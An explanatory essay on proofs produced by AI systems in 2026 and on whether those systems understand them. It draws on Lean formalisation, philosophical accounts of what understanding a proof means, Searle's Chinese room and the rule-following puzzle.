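# Whether AI systems understand the proofs they produce, and how to test for it

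## Proofs, proof checkers and the machine proofs of 2026

A mathematical proof is an argument that derives a statement from stated assumptions. If every step is valid, the statement is true whenever the assumptions are. Until recently people wrote nearly all proofs, and whoever published one could usually explain why it worked. In 2026 AI systems began to prove major conjectures, including the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open since 1859. Their proofs are often valid but very hard to read. Do the systems understand them, and how could anyone find out?

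### Informal and formal proofs

Most published proofs are informal. They are written in ordinary mathematical prose for human readers and leave out the routine steps. For example, an odd number has the form 2k + 1, where k is a whole number, so a textbook would prove in one line that the square of an odd number is odd: if n = 2k + 1, then n² = 4k² + 4k + 1, which is odd. The reader has to multiply out the square and notice that 4k² + 4k is twice a whole number. Breaking Math's *The Mathematicians Who Bet Their Careers on a Microsoft Side Project* explains that mathematicians constantly skip such lines because their audience already knows they are true.

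Longer proofs rely on lemmas, which are intermediate results that the author states and proves separately so as to reuse them. They also rely on theorems from earlier papers, which the author cites without repeating the arguments. How much an author can omit depends on the audience, since a specialist can quickly fill a gap that would stop a student for a week. Occasionally a gap hides an error, and experts have to spend time finding it.

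A formal proof spells out every step in a computer language with exact rules, so that a program can check each one. *Moonshine Conjecture Formalized* (2026) points out that any proof can be broken down into steps small and routine enough for a computer. But fully detailed formal proofs have often been even harder for people to write and understand than ordinary ones.

### Lean, the kernel and Mathlib

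Lean is the most widely used language and checker for formal proofs. It dates from 2013, and according to the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) mathematicians have embraced it more widely than any earlier tool of its kind. Here is the statement about odd squares in Lean, with its proof:

```
theorem odd_square (n : ℕ) (h : ∃ k, n = 2 * k + 1) : ∃ m, n * n = 2 * m + 1 := by
  obtain ⟨k, hk⟩ := h
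  exact ⟨2 * k * k + 2 * k, by rw [hk]; ring⟩
```

The first line, up to the sign `:=`, is the statement that for every natural number n, if n = 2k + 1 for some k, then n·n = 2m + 1 for some m. The symbol ℕ stands for the natural numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on, and ∃ means "there exists". The other two lines are the proof. The second line takes the k from the assumption and labels the equation n = 2k + 1 as `hk`. The third line gives 2k² + 2k as the required m. To justify this choice, `rw [hk]` replaces n by 2k + 1, and `ring`, a command for routine algebra, confirms that the two sides are equal. The textbook version never mentioned m. If the author had entered 2k² + k by mistake, `ring` would have failed and Lean would have reported an error there.

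Commands such as `ring` are small programs that work out the elementary steps and write them down in full. The kernel, the small part of Lean that decides whether each step is allowed, then checks the result. Joachim Breitner explains in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that every proof has to pass the kernel. A bug in `ring` therefore cannot get a false theorem accepted, but a bug in the kernel could, so Lean's developers recommend also running several independently written checkers. The kernel checks code the same way wherever it came from, which is why Lean is so useful for proofs by machines.

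Almost nobody starts a proof from bare logic. Mathlib, the shared library of formal mathematics in Lean, supplies definitions, lemmas and the command `ring`. Mitchell Taylor's *Lean for the working mathematician* (2026) says that Mathlib has over two million lines of carefully curated code, covering most of undergraduate mathematics and a substantial part of graduate mathematics.

Lean strictly separates the statement of a theorem from its proof, so an author who has only the statement can write `sorry` in place of the proof and continue. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026), the text of a lecture, gives the Riemann hypothesis as an example. Its proof in Lean was still `sorry` at the time, but anyone could assume the hypothesis and rigorously formalise the results that depend on it.

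The kernel cannot check whether a statement means what its author intended. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the mathematician Kevin Buzzard's blog, illustrates this with two lines of code that look like Fermat's Last Theorem. They state that for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3, aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ. Lean accepts this statement as well-formed, but it is false because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Anyone who tried to prove it would quickly discover the mistake. A misstatement that happens to be true is more dangerous, because a correct proof of it will pass every check and prove the wrong thing. Finding a specification error like this usually requires a person to read the statement, which can be much less work than reading the proof. Taylor reports that about ten hours of classes taught him enough to check later that AI systems had formalised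 his own papers correctly.

### How a language model produces a proof

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes how likely each possible next token (a short piece of text) is to follow. It writes a proof one token at a time, choosing each based on everything before it, whether the proof is in English or Lean code. Developers first train the model on a very large body of text, including mathematics and programs. They then train it on problems whose answers they can check, adjusting the network to make successful attempts more likely. Current models write out long stretches of working before they answer, in which they try an approach, drop it and try another. In the simplest case, the user just types in the problem. Physics World's *AI-led solutions of Erdős problems spark debate over the future of mathematics* (2026) describes how Liam Price, an amateur mathematician,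 typed a question of Paul Erdős that people had worked on for 60 years into GPT-5.4 Pro and got back a correct proof less than a page long.

Automatic checking guides this process at two points. While working on a problem, an agent (a model that can run programs and act on the results) submits a draft to Lean, receives an error message, rewrites the lines that failed and resubmits until the kernel accepts the whole proof. Many agents can do this in parallel, and failed attempts use only computing time. During training, developers can use the checker's result as the reward. Google DeepMind built AlphaProof around Lean from the outset. In both uses, the checker tests only validity, so a ten-line proof and a ten-thousand-line proof of the same theorem receive the same mark unless the developers add a measure that favours shorter or clearer proofs.

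Models also translate existing proofs into Lean, a task called autoformalization. In 2024, Buzzard set out to formalize the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem over several years. *Calabi-Yau at 50* reports that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, then completed the project in eleven days. The Xena post puts the code at 13 million lines, about six times the size of Mathlib.

The division of labour between people and machines varies. *Copying along Arithmetic Progressions Cannot Simulate Interleaving with Polylogarithmic Loss* (2026), a paper in theoretical computer science, describes how it was made. Agents running models from two companies found the constructions and proofs, drafted the text, wrote the Lean version and reviewed each other's work. The human author chose the questions, read and edited the main text, and reviewed the proofs in the appendix. The author also checked the main definitions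 and statements in Lean, which the kernel cannot do.

### The results of 2026

On 20 May OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its models had disproved the unit distance conjecture. Erdős asked in 1946 how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. He believed that the number never exceeds n^(1 + C/log log n) for some constant C, which grows only slightly faster than n. The model found arbitrarily large sets of n points with at least n^(1 + ε) such pairs, for some fixed ε > 0. Computational Complexity (2026), a blog on theoretical computer science, states the result in this form and names two mathematicians who verified the proof.

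On 8 September, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presented a proof about the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. It showed that a smooth flow in three dimensions can break down in finite time, which settled one of the seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute had offered a million dollars each. According to NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), some 10,000 agents worked for 88 hours and generated around 130 billion tokens. Mathematicians judged the 166-page manuscript correct but found it very hard to learn from. The Lean version took another 17 hours, according to OpenAI's account, quoted in Simon Willison's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026).

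In early October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts at once, all from a model it had not made public. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reported that they fall into 372 groups of results and came from about 4,000 problems that the company had given the model. Around 45% of the manuscripts came with some Lean code. Three manuscripts, all without Lean code, have since been retracted because of a sign error.

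On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (Kit Yates, 2026) describes the hypothesis in plain terms as the claim that the actual distribution of the prime numbers never strays too far from the expected pattern. The proof consists of about 17 million lines of Lean, and the communities that maintain Lean and Mathlib certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

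### Truth, validity and understanding

Three questions about such a result are easy to confuse: whether the theorem is true, whether this text is a valid proof of it, and whether anyone understands why it holds.

Truth is a property of the theorem alone. The Riemann hypothesis was as true in 2025 as it is now, yet *Mathematics in the Age of AI* (Tao, 2026) refers to the steady stream of purported proofs of it familiar to every mathematician with a public email address. Those attempts had a true conclusion but did not prove it. By contrast, the theorems in the three retracted OpenAI manuscripts may be true or false, now that the arguments for them have been withdrawn. A valid proof establishes that a theorem is true, but a faulty one does not show whether it is true or false.

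Well before the machine proofs of 2026, people could understand a proof without being certain it was valid, or verify one without fully understanding it. Peter Scholze, a winner of the Fields Medal, had proved a theorem with Dustin Clausen. He understood the argument best but was not entirely sure of it, so in 2020 he asked the users of Lean to check it, in what became the Liquid Tensor Experiment. According to a presentation from Lean (2026), Scholze had "small lingering doubts", and the team led by Johan Commelin verified and simplified the proof without fully understanding it, using Lean as a guide.

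Formalisation can also deepen understanding. Taylor thinks that people who formalise a theorem to the standard of Mathlib gain perhaps the deepest understanding of it possible, because they have to look for the best way to state it and the most efficient way to prove it. When he wants a quick check that a theorem is correct, he lets a language model write the code. The kernel accepts the resulting file either way, so acceptance alone does not show how much understanding went into it.

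The third question also depends on who is supposed to understand the proof. It used to be fairly safe to assume that a human author understood their own proof, since they could normally explain the argument and readers could write to ask. With a machine proof, the readers, the person who ran the system and the system itself might each understand it or fail to. Tao notes that a public database of Erdős's problems already holds dozens of AI-generated submissions, and that in several cases the people who submitted them said they weren't qualified to verify them. In August he warned that mathematicians might soon have a proof of a major theorem that had passed every check but that nobody could explain.

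People can be far from understanding a proof that has already been checked, as the case of the Riemann hypothesis shows. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) is a 265-page working draft that the number theorist Michael Rubinstein wrote with the help of three AI systems. It aims to give an account of the proof that people can read. The version of 22 November reduces the theorem to thirteen hypotheses in classical terms but proves none of them outright, so readers still have to go to the Lean code for those steps.

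None of this settles whether Claude understands the proof. Students often fail to follow arguments that their teachers understand, so readers' difficulty with a text is weak evidence about whether its author understands it. A clear text is not conclusive either, because someone can recite a lucid proof from memory without being able to answer any questions about it.

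## What it is to understand a proof

The difference between reciting a proof and understanding it appears even in elementary arithmetic, as with the theorem that n³ − n is divisible by 6 for every integer n. When n = 7, for example, n³ − n = 336 = 6 × 56.

### Three proofs of one theorem

The factoring proof rewrites n³ − n as (n − 1)n(n + 1), a product of three consecutive integers. One of any two consecutive integers is even, and one of any three is a multiple of 3. So 2 and 3 both divide the product, and because they have no common factor, 6 divides it too.

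In the remainder proof, we divide n by 6 and write n = 6q + r, where the remainder r is 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5. Then n³ = (6q + r)³ = 216q³ + 108q²r + 18qr² + r³. Every term except r³ is a multiple of 6, so n³ − n and r³ − r differ by a multiple of 6, and we only need to check six cases. For r = 0 to 5, r³ − r equals 0, 0, 6, 24, 60 and 120, which are all divisible by 6.

The padded proof calls the expression f(n) and first shows that f is an odd function, meaning that f(−n) = −f(n). It then shows that f(n + 1) − f(n) = 3n(n + 1) and that f(n) is positive whenever n is at least 2. After that, it repeats the remainder proof line by line without using any of these facts. They are padding, which means an editor could remove them without damaging the argument.

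All three would pass if written out in Lean. Someone who has only the padded proof and has checked every line knows that the theorem is true, but may not know which lines the proof depends on. They may also not notice that the unneeded lines contain a complete proof, shorter than the one the text uses. Since n or n + 1 is even, 3n(n + 1) is always a multiple of 6. So f starts at f(0) = 0 and changes by a multiple of 6 at each step up, which proves the theorem for all positive integers. Because f is odd, the theorem also holds for the negative ones.

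Even with the padding removed, the remainder proof doesn't show why the number is 6, because the six values just turn out to be multiples of 6. In the factoring proof, the reader can see that the 2 and the 3 come from neighbouring integers. So a person can fully understand the remainder proof and still not understand why the theorem is true.

### Why mathematicians want more than a valid proof

Mathematicians often prove the same theorem several times, even though one proof is enough to establish, for example, that 6 divides n³ − n. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Philosophy of Mathematical Practice* gives why they do this as an example of the questions in its field. The habit would make little sense if they wanted only certainty.

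William Thurston, who won the Fields Medal in 1982, considered understanding more important than certainty. In *On proof and progress in mathematics* (1994), he asks how mathematicians advance human understanding of mathematics. He chose not to start by asking how they prove theorems, because that question assumes that progress in mathematics consists of proving theorems.

Thurston's best-known example is the four-colour theorem, which says that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring countries differ. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976 with an enormous computation, and many mathematicians were unhappy with the proof. *Mathematical Understanding* (Avigad, 2026) quotes a passage in which Thurston attributed this less to doubts about correctness than to "a continuing desire for human understanding of a proof". He compared the situation to that of people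 new to computers who print out the first 10,000 primes and then find that they never really wanted the list. Two years before his death, he wrote more bluntly in an online answer, reproduced in Bessis's *The fall of the theorem economy*, that the product of mathematics is "clarity and understanding", not theorems by themselves.

This aim doesn't tell us how to recognise understanding, and Thurston doesn't speak for all mathematicians. *As Thurston Says* traces how often philosophers and educators have cited his essay, and contrasts it with the views of equally distinguished mathematicians whose use of digital technology suggests a very different picture of mathematical practice.

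### Seeing the plan

Henri Poincaré asked in 1908 whether understanding a demonstration just means checking each step in turn. For some people it does, he wrote, but most also want to know why the steps "are linked together in one order rather than in another". Until they know, the steps seem to them "engendered by caprice". Hamami and Morris (2024) take this answer as their starting point in *Understanding in mathematics*. In *Plans and Planning in Mathematical Proofs*, Hamami and Morris (2019) quote his related remark that it is no use admiring the mason's work in a great building without understanding the architect's general plan.

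The line about odd functions in the padded proof is capricious, but steps can also seem capricious in a proof with no padding. *Beyond World Models* (Gupta and Pruthi, 2026) gives the example of Don Zagier's one-sentence proof that every prime p that leaves remainder 1 when divided by 4 is a sum of two squares, as 13 = 2² + 3². Zagier considers all triples of natural numbers x, y, z with x² + 4yz = p and pairs them off in two ways. One pairing leaves exactly one triple over, so the number of triples is odd. The other pairing swaps y and z. Because the number of triples is odd, this pairing must also leave some triple over, and in that triple y = z, which gives p = x² + (2y)². Checking this takes little more than school algebra, but it doesn't show why anyone would think of those triples, and many mathematicians who can verify the proof struggle to understand it.

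Hamami and Morris define understanding a proof in terms of its plan. They describe a plan as a tree with the intention to show the theorem at the top. The author divides that intention into smaller tasks, and divides those in turn, down to single inferences that need no further planning. A person understands the proof if and only if she has been able to "rationally reconstruct" this plan. She has to recover the tree, so that she can see which larger task each step serves. She also has to reproduce the decisions behind it by her own reasoning, so that she can see why someone with a given goal would divide it that way.

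Here are the top levels of two of the trees for n³ − n, with the decision behind each.

| | Factoring proof | Remainder proof |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Show that 6 divides n³ − n | Show that 6 divides n³ − n |
| Tasks, in order | Show that n³ − n = (n − 1)n(n + 1); show that 2 divides the product; show that 3 divides it; infer that 6 does | Show that n³ − n and r³ − r differ by a multiple of 6; show that 6 divides r³ − r for each remainder r; infer that 6 divides n³ − n |
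| Reason for dividing it this way | A number that divides one factor divides the whole product | Six cases stand in for infinitely many |

The padded proof has the same tree as the remainder proof, and the lines about odd functions have no place in that tree, so a reader who tries to find a purpose for every line will fail. Hamami and Morris say that a reader can still construct a rational plan for a proof that came about by luck or from a faulty plan. They add that readers quite often come to understand a proof much better than its author did.

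The structure of a proof, in this sense, is its plan: the main idea, the parts, the purpose of each part and how the parts depend on one another. Understanding a proof means grasping this structure, which takes more than being able to recite or check the lines.

Recovering the tree is often the easier half. Hamami and Morris's main example is James McKay's 1959 proof of a theorem about finite groups. A group is a set with a multiplication that has an identity element, written 1, and an inverse for every element. The theorem states that if a prime p divides the number n of elements in a group, then the number of solutions of xᵖ = 1 is a multiple of p. McKay considers all lists of p elements whose product is 1. There are nᵖ⁻¹ of them, because the first p − 1 entries can be chosen freely and determine the last. Moving the first entry to the end gives another such list. Repeating this move leaves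 a list unchanged if all its entries are equal, and otherwise produces a set of p different lists. If there are r lists with all entries equal and s sets of p lists, then r + sp = nᵖ⁻¹. Since p divides n, it also divides r, which is the number of solutions.

A reader can check all this and still wonder where the lists came from. The answer is in McKay's introduction, which treats the case p = 2. Each row of the group's multiplication table contains the identity exactly once, and the identities off the diagonal come in pairs, because ab = 1 implies ba = 1. The number of rows is even, so the number of identities on the diagonal, where x² = 1, is even too. McKay's lists generalise the entries of this table, and moving an element from the front to the end generalises the swap of a and b. Somebody who has seen the table could have thought of the proof, and on the plan account that is what the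 puzzled reader was missing.

### Understanding as a set of abilities

In his 2008 chapter *Understanding Proofs*, the philosopher and logician Jeremy Avigad starts from what a person can do. He lists eleven abilities, any of which people may have in mind when they say that someone understands a proof. Hamami and Morris reproduce the list and sort the abilities into three groups.

| Group | Abilities |
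|---|---|
| Reconstructing the plan | Outline the proof; tell the key points from the routine ones; explain why certain steps are natural; say where the proof needs each assumption; see it as an adaptation of a simpler proof |
| Checking the proof | Answer challenges and fill in details; generalise the theorem, or weaken its conclusion and assumptions together |
| General mathematical skill | Put the proof in different terms; give natural examples; calculate a quantity or describe an object that the theorem guarantees; relate the proof to a diagram |

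The person who has only checked the padded proof can fill in details and perhaps do nothing else on the list. Someone who understands the remainder proof can identify the reduction to six cases as the key point and the arithmetic as routine. They can also say where the proof needs n to be an integer. If n is not an integer, there is no remainder, and n = ½ gives −3/8.

The two accounts mostly agree, and Hamami and Morris call them compatible, since one describes the process of coming to understand a proof and the other describes the resulting state. The accounts differ over how much understanding a proof includes. Suppose a student can outline and motivate the factoring proof but doesn't see that the same idea proves that the product of any four consecutive integers is divisible by 24. Hamami and Morris suggest that generalising is not part of understanding a proof, so on their account the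 student may understand it fully. Avigad's list includes generalising, so on his account the student lacks part of that understanding. However, his list ends with "and so on", and he doesn't give a minimum that would count as understanding.

In his more recent work, Avigad extends the idea from proofs to mathematics in general. He takes knowledge to be the definitions, theorems and proofs that people have at a given time, and understanding to be what enables them to use and add to that knowledge. Part of his evidence is that when people are asked what they mean by saying that a student understands complex analysis, they usually describe the problems the student can solve and the theorems the student can apply. He once tried to describe understanding as a collection of procedures but found this too fine-grained, because a proof may only need someone to recognise that a fact about numbers is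 an instance of a general theorem in algebra, however they come to recognise it. He deliberately leaves aside how a student, a community or a neural network carries out such steps.

One objection is that abilities are only outward signs of understanding. Education researchers often separate procedural knowledge, the ability to carry out calculations, from the conceptual knowledge that lets a student handle unfamiliar ones. Avigad replies that abilities can explain behaviour, because some are built from others. Adding long numbers, for instance, requires adding single digits and keeping track of place value. This reply is most convincing if the abilities carry over to new cases, since a student could memorise an outline of the factoring proof and appear to have worked it out.

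### Proofs that show why a theorem is true

The factoring proof seems to give a reason for the theorem, while the remainder proof only confirms it. Avigad gives a richer pair of proofs like this. The theorem is that if two numbers are each a sum of two squares, then so is their product. For example, 5 = 2² + 1² and 13 = 3² + 2², and their product is 65 = 4² + 7². One proof is to multiply out (a² + b²)(c² + d²) and rearrange the result as (ac − bd)² + (ad + bc)². This uses only school algebra, but it doesn't explain why the theorem is true.

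The alternative proof uses the Gaussian integers, which are complex numbers a + bi where a and b are integers and i² = −1. The norm of a + bi is (a + bi)(a − bi), which equals a² + b², so the sums of two squares are exactly the norms. A short argument shows that the norm of a product is the product of the norms, and the theorem follows. Seen this way, the algebraic identity looks like a consequence of how complex numbers multiply.

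Mark Steiner's 1978 paper *Mathematical Explanation* began the modern philosophical debate about what makes a proof like this explanatory. Steiner looked for a characterising property, one that distinguishes the object in the theorem from others of its family. On his account, an explanatory proof makes it evident that the result depends on this property. If someone substitutes a different object, the theorem should fail or change, and the proof should let them see why. In the factoring proof, the property is being a product of three consecutive integers. The expression n³ + n equals n(n² + 1), which is not such a product, and the theorem fails for it at n = 1, where the value is 2. With the remainder proof, the only way to find out whether the theorem still holds is to calculate the new values.

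Marc Lange ties explanation to what people find striking about a theorem. A proof explains a striking uniformity or symmetry in the result if it derives the result from a similar feature of the set-up. Here the striking feature is that every integer gives a multiple of 6. The factoring proof treats all integers alike, but the remainder proof sorts them into six classes and gets the same answer six times, which leaves the agreement looking like a coincidence. On this view, a theorem with nothing striking about it may have no explanatory proof, because nothing about it calls for explanation. Steiner's account does not depend on what people find striking.

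So the accounts differ on the remainder proof. By the plan account, a reader can understand it completely, but they would need to know that splitting the integers into cases is a standard method. The reader needs the same knowledge in Hamami and Morris's example, a proof that n² + 3n is always even. By Steiner's and Lange's accounts, the remainder proof is unexplanatory however well anyone understands it. Some mathematicians would deny that it offers anything to understand. Avigad (2023), in *Varieties of Mathematical Understanding*, quotes a colleague who says mathematicians often remark of their own proofs that "there is nothing to understand here, it's only a computation".

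Avigad gives a much larger example of the same attitude. In 1930 Ott-Heinrich Keller conjectured that whenever equal cubes fill a space of any dimension, two of them must share a complete face. By 2002 only dimension 7 was open. Mathematicians reduced that case to a question about a finite network. Joshua Brakensiek and three colleagues then used a SAT solver, a program that tests whether a logical formula has a solution, to show that the conjecture holds there. One mathematician told Avigad not to expect others to be interested because this was a "finite computation", although checking six remainders is also a finite computation.

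Avigad is less dismissive. He points out that ideas of proper understanding change. Even Descartes, who used algebra to solve geometric problems, did not count a problem as solved until he had turned the answer back into a geometric construction. The remainder proof also has the advantage that its method can decide, for any polynomial with integer coefficients and any divisor, whether the divisor divides the polynomial's value at every integer. The expression n³ + 5n does not factor into consecutive integers, but for r = 0 to 5 it takes the values 0, 6, 18, 42, 84 and 150, which are all multiples of 6, so 6 always divides it. A person who understands why this check works has a tool that the factoring proof does not provide. The factoring proof better explains why the divisor is 6, but people also want other things from a proof.

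### Knowing and feeling

A person can know that 6 divides n³ − n without having seen any proof, because a teacher told them or because Lean accepted one. Enayat (2026), in *Mathematics in the Age of the Reproduction of Intelligence*, recalls PYTHIAGORA, a machine that the mathematician Yehuda Rav imagined in 1999. It would decide any suitably stated problem that a mathematician typed in, but would provide none of the methods, constructions and connections found in proofs. *Epistemic Value of Proof* argues that being translatable into a formal system is neither sufficient nor necessary for a proof to have epistemic value. If so, a flawed argument could still be worth reading for its ideas.

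The feeling of understanding is different again. Avigad writes that the Gaussian-integer proof typically brings on an "aha moment", and that even experts get a warm feeling from it, which he takes as a sign that there is something to explain. But the feeling can mislead. A student might read the factoring proof, feel that they understand it, and conclude that the divisor depends only on the exponent, without noticing that the proof relies on the factors being consecutive integers. Because n³ − n is always divisible by 1 × 2 × 3 = 6, the student would expect n⁴ − n to be divisible by 1 × 2 × 3 × 4 = 24, but for n = 2 it equals 14.

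Conversely, a careful reader of the remainder proof might answer every question about it and still feel uneasy, rightly suspecting that the theorem has a better reason. Poincaré described the lack of understanding partly by how the steps appear to the reader, but a real insight and an imagined one can appear the same. We can tell them apart by the reader's abilities, because the student's prediction about n⁴ − n fails however confident the student feels.

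### Degrees of understanding

People can understand a proof to different degrees, even though its validity is all or nothing. Hamami and Morris propose to measure understanding by how much of the proof's plan someone has reconstructed, perhaps giving more weight to the harder parts. Because the plan is a tree, we can also identify which parts someone hasn't understood. A reader who follows the factorisation but doesn't see why three consecutive integers must include a multiple of 3 has a gap in only one branch. When people say without qualification that someone understands a proof, they apply a threshold that depends on the context. Hamami and Morris consider it an empirical question where that threshold lies.

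On the ability account, understanding comes in degrees because people can have more or fewer of the relevant abilities, and because expectations vary. Avigad notes that a mathematical object either is a group or isn't, but a student's understanding of groups differs from an expert's.

A single scale probably couldn't rank everyone's understanding of a proof. A lecturer might be able to explain the plan of a long proof but have forgotten how half the lemmas go, while a student might be able to justify every line but not summarise it. Most of the tree lies near the bottom, so a plain count of reconstructed parts might favour the student, even though the lecturer has what Poincaré was asking for. The logician John Alan Robinson, whom Hamami and Morris quote, even thought it essential to ignore the details in order to see the main architecture. Hamami and Morris leave open whether the threshold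 for understanding should depend on particular parts of the plan, such as its upper levels.

The longest proofs may be too much for one person to understand fully. Avigad quotes a 2019 post in which Kevin Buzzard lists what a complete understanding of the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem would require. The list includes Langlands's work on cyclic base change, Mazur's work on the Eisenstein ideal, and a delicate technical theory for parts of which the only useful reference seemed to be what one colleague knew. Buzzard knew people who had mastered each of these subjects, but he was not at all sure that any one of them would feel confident answering questions on all of it.

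## Whether a machine can be the one that understands

When Buzzard doubted whether anyone understood the whole proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, he assumed that people can understand proofs. Philosophers disagree about whether computers can, largely because they disagree about what understanding is.

### The argument from abilities

Delarivière and Van Kerkhove (2017), in *The “Artificial Mathematician” Objection*, give that name to the view that computers could never understand mathematics. In the debate over the four-colour theorem, critics complained that computers were unreliable, that nobody could survey their proofs and that they had no understanding of what they were doing. But people make mistakes too, and some of their proofs are also too long to survey. That leaves understanding as the supposed difference, and the reply to the objection has two premises:

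1. To understand a piece of mathematics is to have the abilities that mathematical practice considers appropriate and valuable for it.
2. Nothing rules out a computer having those abilities.

If both are true, a computer could understand mathematics, and one with enough of the abilities would. No single ability is essential.

The definition follows Avigad's account. To defend it, Delarivière and Van Kerkhove imagine a job interview for a research mathematician. The interviewer can't look into the candidate's mind, so she asks questions. She would be sceptical if someone recommended a candidate who had the correct mental picture of a proof but no mathematical abilities. They think she should be equally sceptical of a claim that a candidate with all the relevant abilities understood nothing. They add that people who define understanding by what a thinker is made of can exclude anyone they like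 without saying why the difference matters.

However, the interview only shows how people find out whether someone understands, so the abilities could still be mere signs of understanding. *Machine understanding*, by Chen, Grimm and colleagues, illustrates the problem with two imaginary programs that predict how far an object falls in a given time. One looks up the answer in a table of measurements, and the other computes d = ½gt². On one test, the table gets 83% of the answers right, while the formula gets 76% because it ignores air resistance. Anyone who equates understanding with the score has to say that the table understands falling objects better. A defender of the ability account can reply that the test was too narrow, since only the formula gives an answer for a time that isn't in the table. So the example counts against equating understanding with a score on one fixed test, but not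 against equating it with a general ability.

Sullivan accepts that understanding involves abilities but argues that it is an equivocation to conclude that understanding is a kind of know-how. If the relevant abilities come from knowing facts instead, a computer would need knowledge to understand. As Chen and colleagues point out, philosophers usually take knowledge to require beliefs, and it is controversial whether current AI systems have any.

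Stuart, in *A New Account of Pragmatic Understanding*, says understanding requires skills that the person is responsible for having. Delarivière and Van Kerkhove discuss a similar issue in a fictional dialogue, in which a computer proves the "Spamlet theorem" and a mathematician wonders whether to congratulate its programmer. The computer points out that the programmer had tried to prove the theorem and failed, even with hints, and that nobody credits the mathematician's theorems to her teachers. This is a good answer about who deserves credit for the proof, but it doesn't show that a system can be responsible for skills its developers trained into it.

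People are less doubtful than they used to be that a computer could have the abilities. Mathematicians rely on analogies, vague intuitions and a sense of what is interesting, and it seemed that a programmer would first have to turn all of this into exact rules. Delarivière and Van Kerkhove reply that exact rules at a low level could produce informal thinking at a higher one. There may be no exact laws about clouds, for example, but there are laws about molecules, and a good enough simulation of the molecules would produce clouds. Language models fit this description fairly well, since their code specifies how to multiply and add numbers, and nobody wrote rules for finding a proof into it.

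When they wrote this, automated provers had produced little that mathematicians cared about. The results of 2026 show that computers can find deep proofs, but finding a proof is only one ability, and a program may have it without the others. Herbert Gelernter's early geometry program proved that a triangle ABC with AB = AC has equal angles at B and C by comparing the triangle with its mirror image, ACB. Because AB = AC, AC = AB and BC = CB, the two triangles are congruent, so the angle at B equals the angle at C. The proof is ingenious, but the program found it without any means of appreciating that.

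### Searle's Chinese room

John Searle's 1980 paper *Minds, Brains, and Programs* argues that running the right program is never enough for understanding, however good the results are. Searle imagines a person who knows no Chinese, alone in a room with a rulebook. People outside send in questions written in Chinese. The person follows the rules to match the symbols by shape and sends back answers that make sense to Chinese speakers, but doesn't understand a word of the questions or answers.

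This thought experiment is easy to adapt to proofs. A clerk has a list of all the numbers inside a language model, with instructions for combining them. Someone passes in a coded request to prove that 6 divides n³ − n. After multiplying and adding for a very long time, the clerk passes out the factoring proof in code, with no idea that it has anything to do with consecutive integers.

In later work Searle put the argument in roughly this form:

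1. A program works only with the shapes of symbols.
2. To understand, a thinker needs symbols that mean something to it.
3. Working with shapes is not enough to give symbols meaning.

So running a program is not enough for understanding.

The room is meant to show that working with shapes can't produce meaning. The best-known objection, the "systems reply", is that we should look for understanding in the whole system, which includes the person, the rulebook and the notes. On this view, the system understands Chinese even though the person doesn't, much as a brain can understand Chinese although no single neuron does.

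Searle answered that the person could memorise the rulebook, do all the calculations mentally and leave the room. The person would then contain the whole system and still understand no Chinese. Defenders of the systems reply say this doesn't show that the system lacks understanding, because the person may be running a second thinker whose understanding they don't share. The person can't say in English what the last Chinese answer was about, but gives a sensible reply when asked in Chinese, which could mean that one head holds two sets of abilities. Searle thought the idea of a second understander was absurd. The disagreement rests on intuitions about a case that no real person could carry out.

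The systems reply also makes it important to specify which system we mean. Chen and colleagues distinguish between a trained model, a model with tools, and a larger group that may include people. In such a group, the understanding need not be in any one member. With OpenAI's Navier-Stokes proof, it could turn out that no single agent understood the structure but the whole group of agents could still answer questions about it.

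Other critics reject the claim that a program's symbols have no meaning. Chen and colleagues describe the view that a language model's words refer to real things because the people who wrote its training texts were in contact with those things. Opponents say the model itself must have contact with the world through senses and movement, or must intend to communicate. The first requirement seems less pressing in mathematics, since people have no physical contact with numbers.

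The claim that understanding requires intention is harder to dismiss. In *The Work of Mathematical Production in the Age of AI*, Hadari and Koberda (2026) define mathematical understanding as directed at an object, so it requires more than a well-organised body of information. They leave open whether artificial systems have this directedness.

Tanswell and Berg, in *The Philosophical Prospects of Large Language Models in the Future of Mathematics*, consider a related argument based on Hamami and Morris's account of plans. On this argument, a written proof reports an activity that its author planned and carried out, as a travel diary reports a journey, but a language model that writes "we need to show" has no such activity to report. Tanswell and Berg are sympathetic but worry that this sets a standard no AI could meet, simply because it isn't human. Even if the model wrote without a plan,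 it might still understand the proof afterwards. Hamami and Morris allow that a reader can reconstruct a plan for a proof that came about by luck, and a model can read its own output.

### The rule-following argument

Tanswell and Berg's main argument is about whether mathematicians can rely on what a language model produces. It adapts a puzzle that Saul Kripke drew from Wittgenstein. Anyone who has learned to add has seen only finitely many sums. Those sums also fit "quus", a function that matches addition until the total passes some number larger than any people have used so far, so we can't tell from any record of correct sums whether someone has learned addition or quus. A model might diverge from people in stranger ways. Tanswell and Berg imagine one for which 2 + 2 = 4 everywhere except on line 1,389 of a proof, where 2 + 2 = 5.

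They conclude from this that a language model's output can't give properly mathematical justification, even if the model becomes more reliable than any mathematician. The table sets out the steps.

| Premise | Objection | Their reply |
|---|---|---|
| A model learns from finitely many examples, which always fit more than one rule | People learn from finitely many examples too | People share a biology and culture, and long experience shows that they rarely diverge |
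| Past success therefore can't guarantee that the model uses our concepts | Only a sceptic about all knowledge would worry about this | Models already behave in strange and unpredictable ways, so the risk is real |
| Mathematical justification requires more than a high probability of being right | Human proofs contain errors as well | A primality test that is almost certainly right still isn't a proof, even if long human proofs go wrong more often |
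| Checking can't make up the difference | People can read the proof, or Lean can check it | People are bad at watching for rare errors, and Lean only checks what a model has translated for it |

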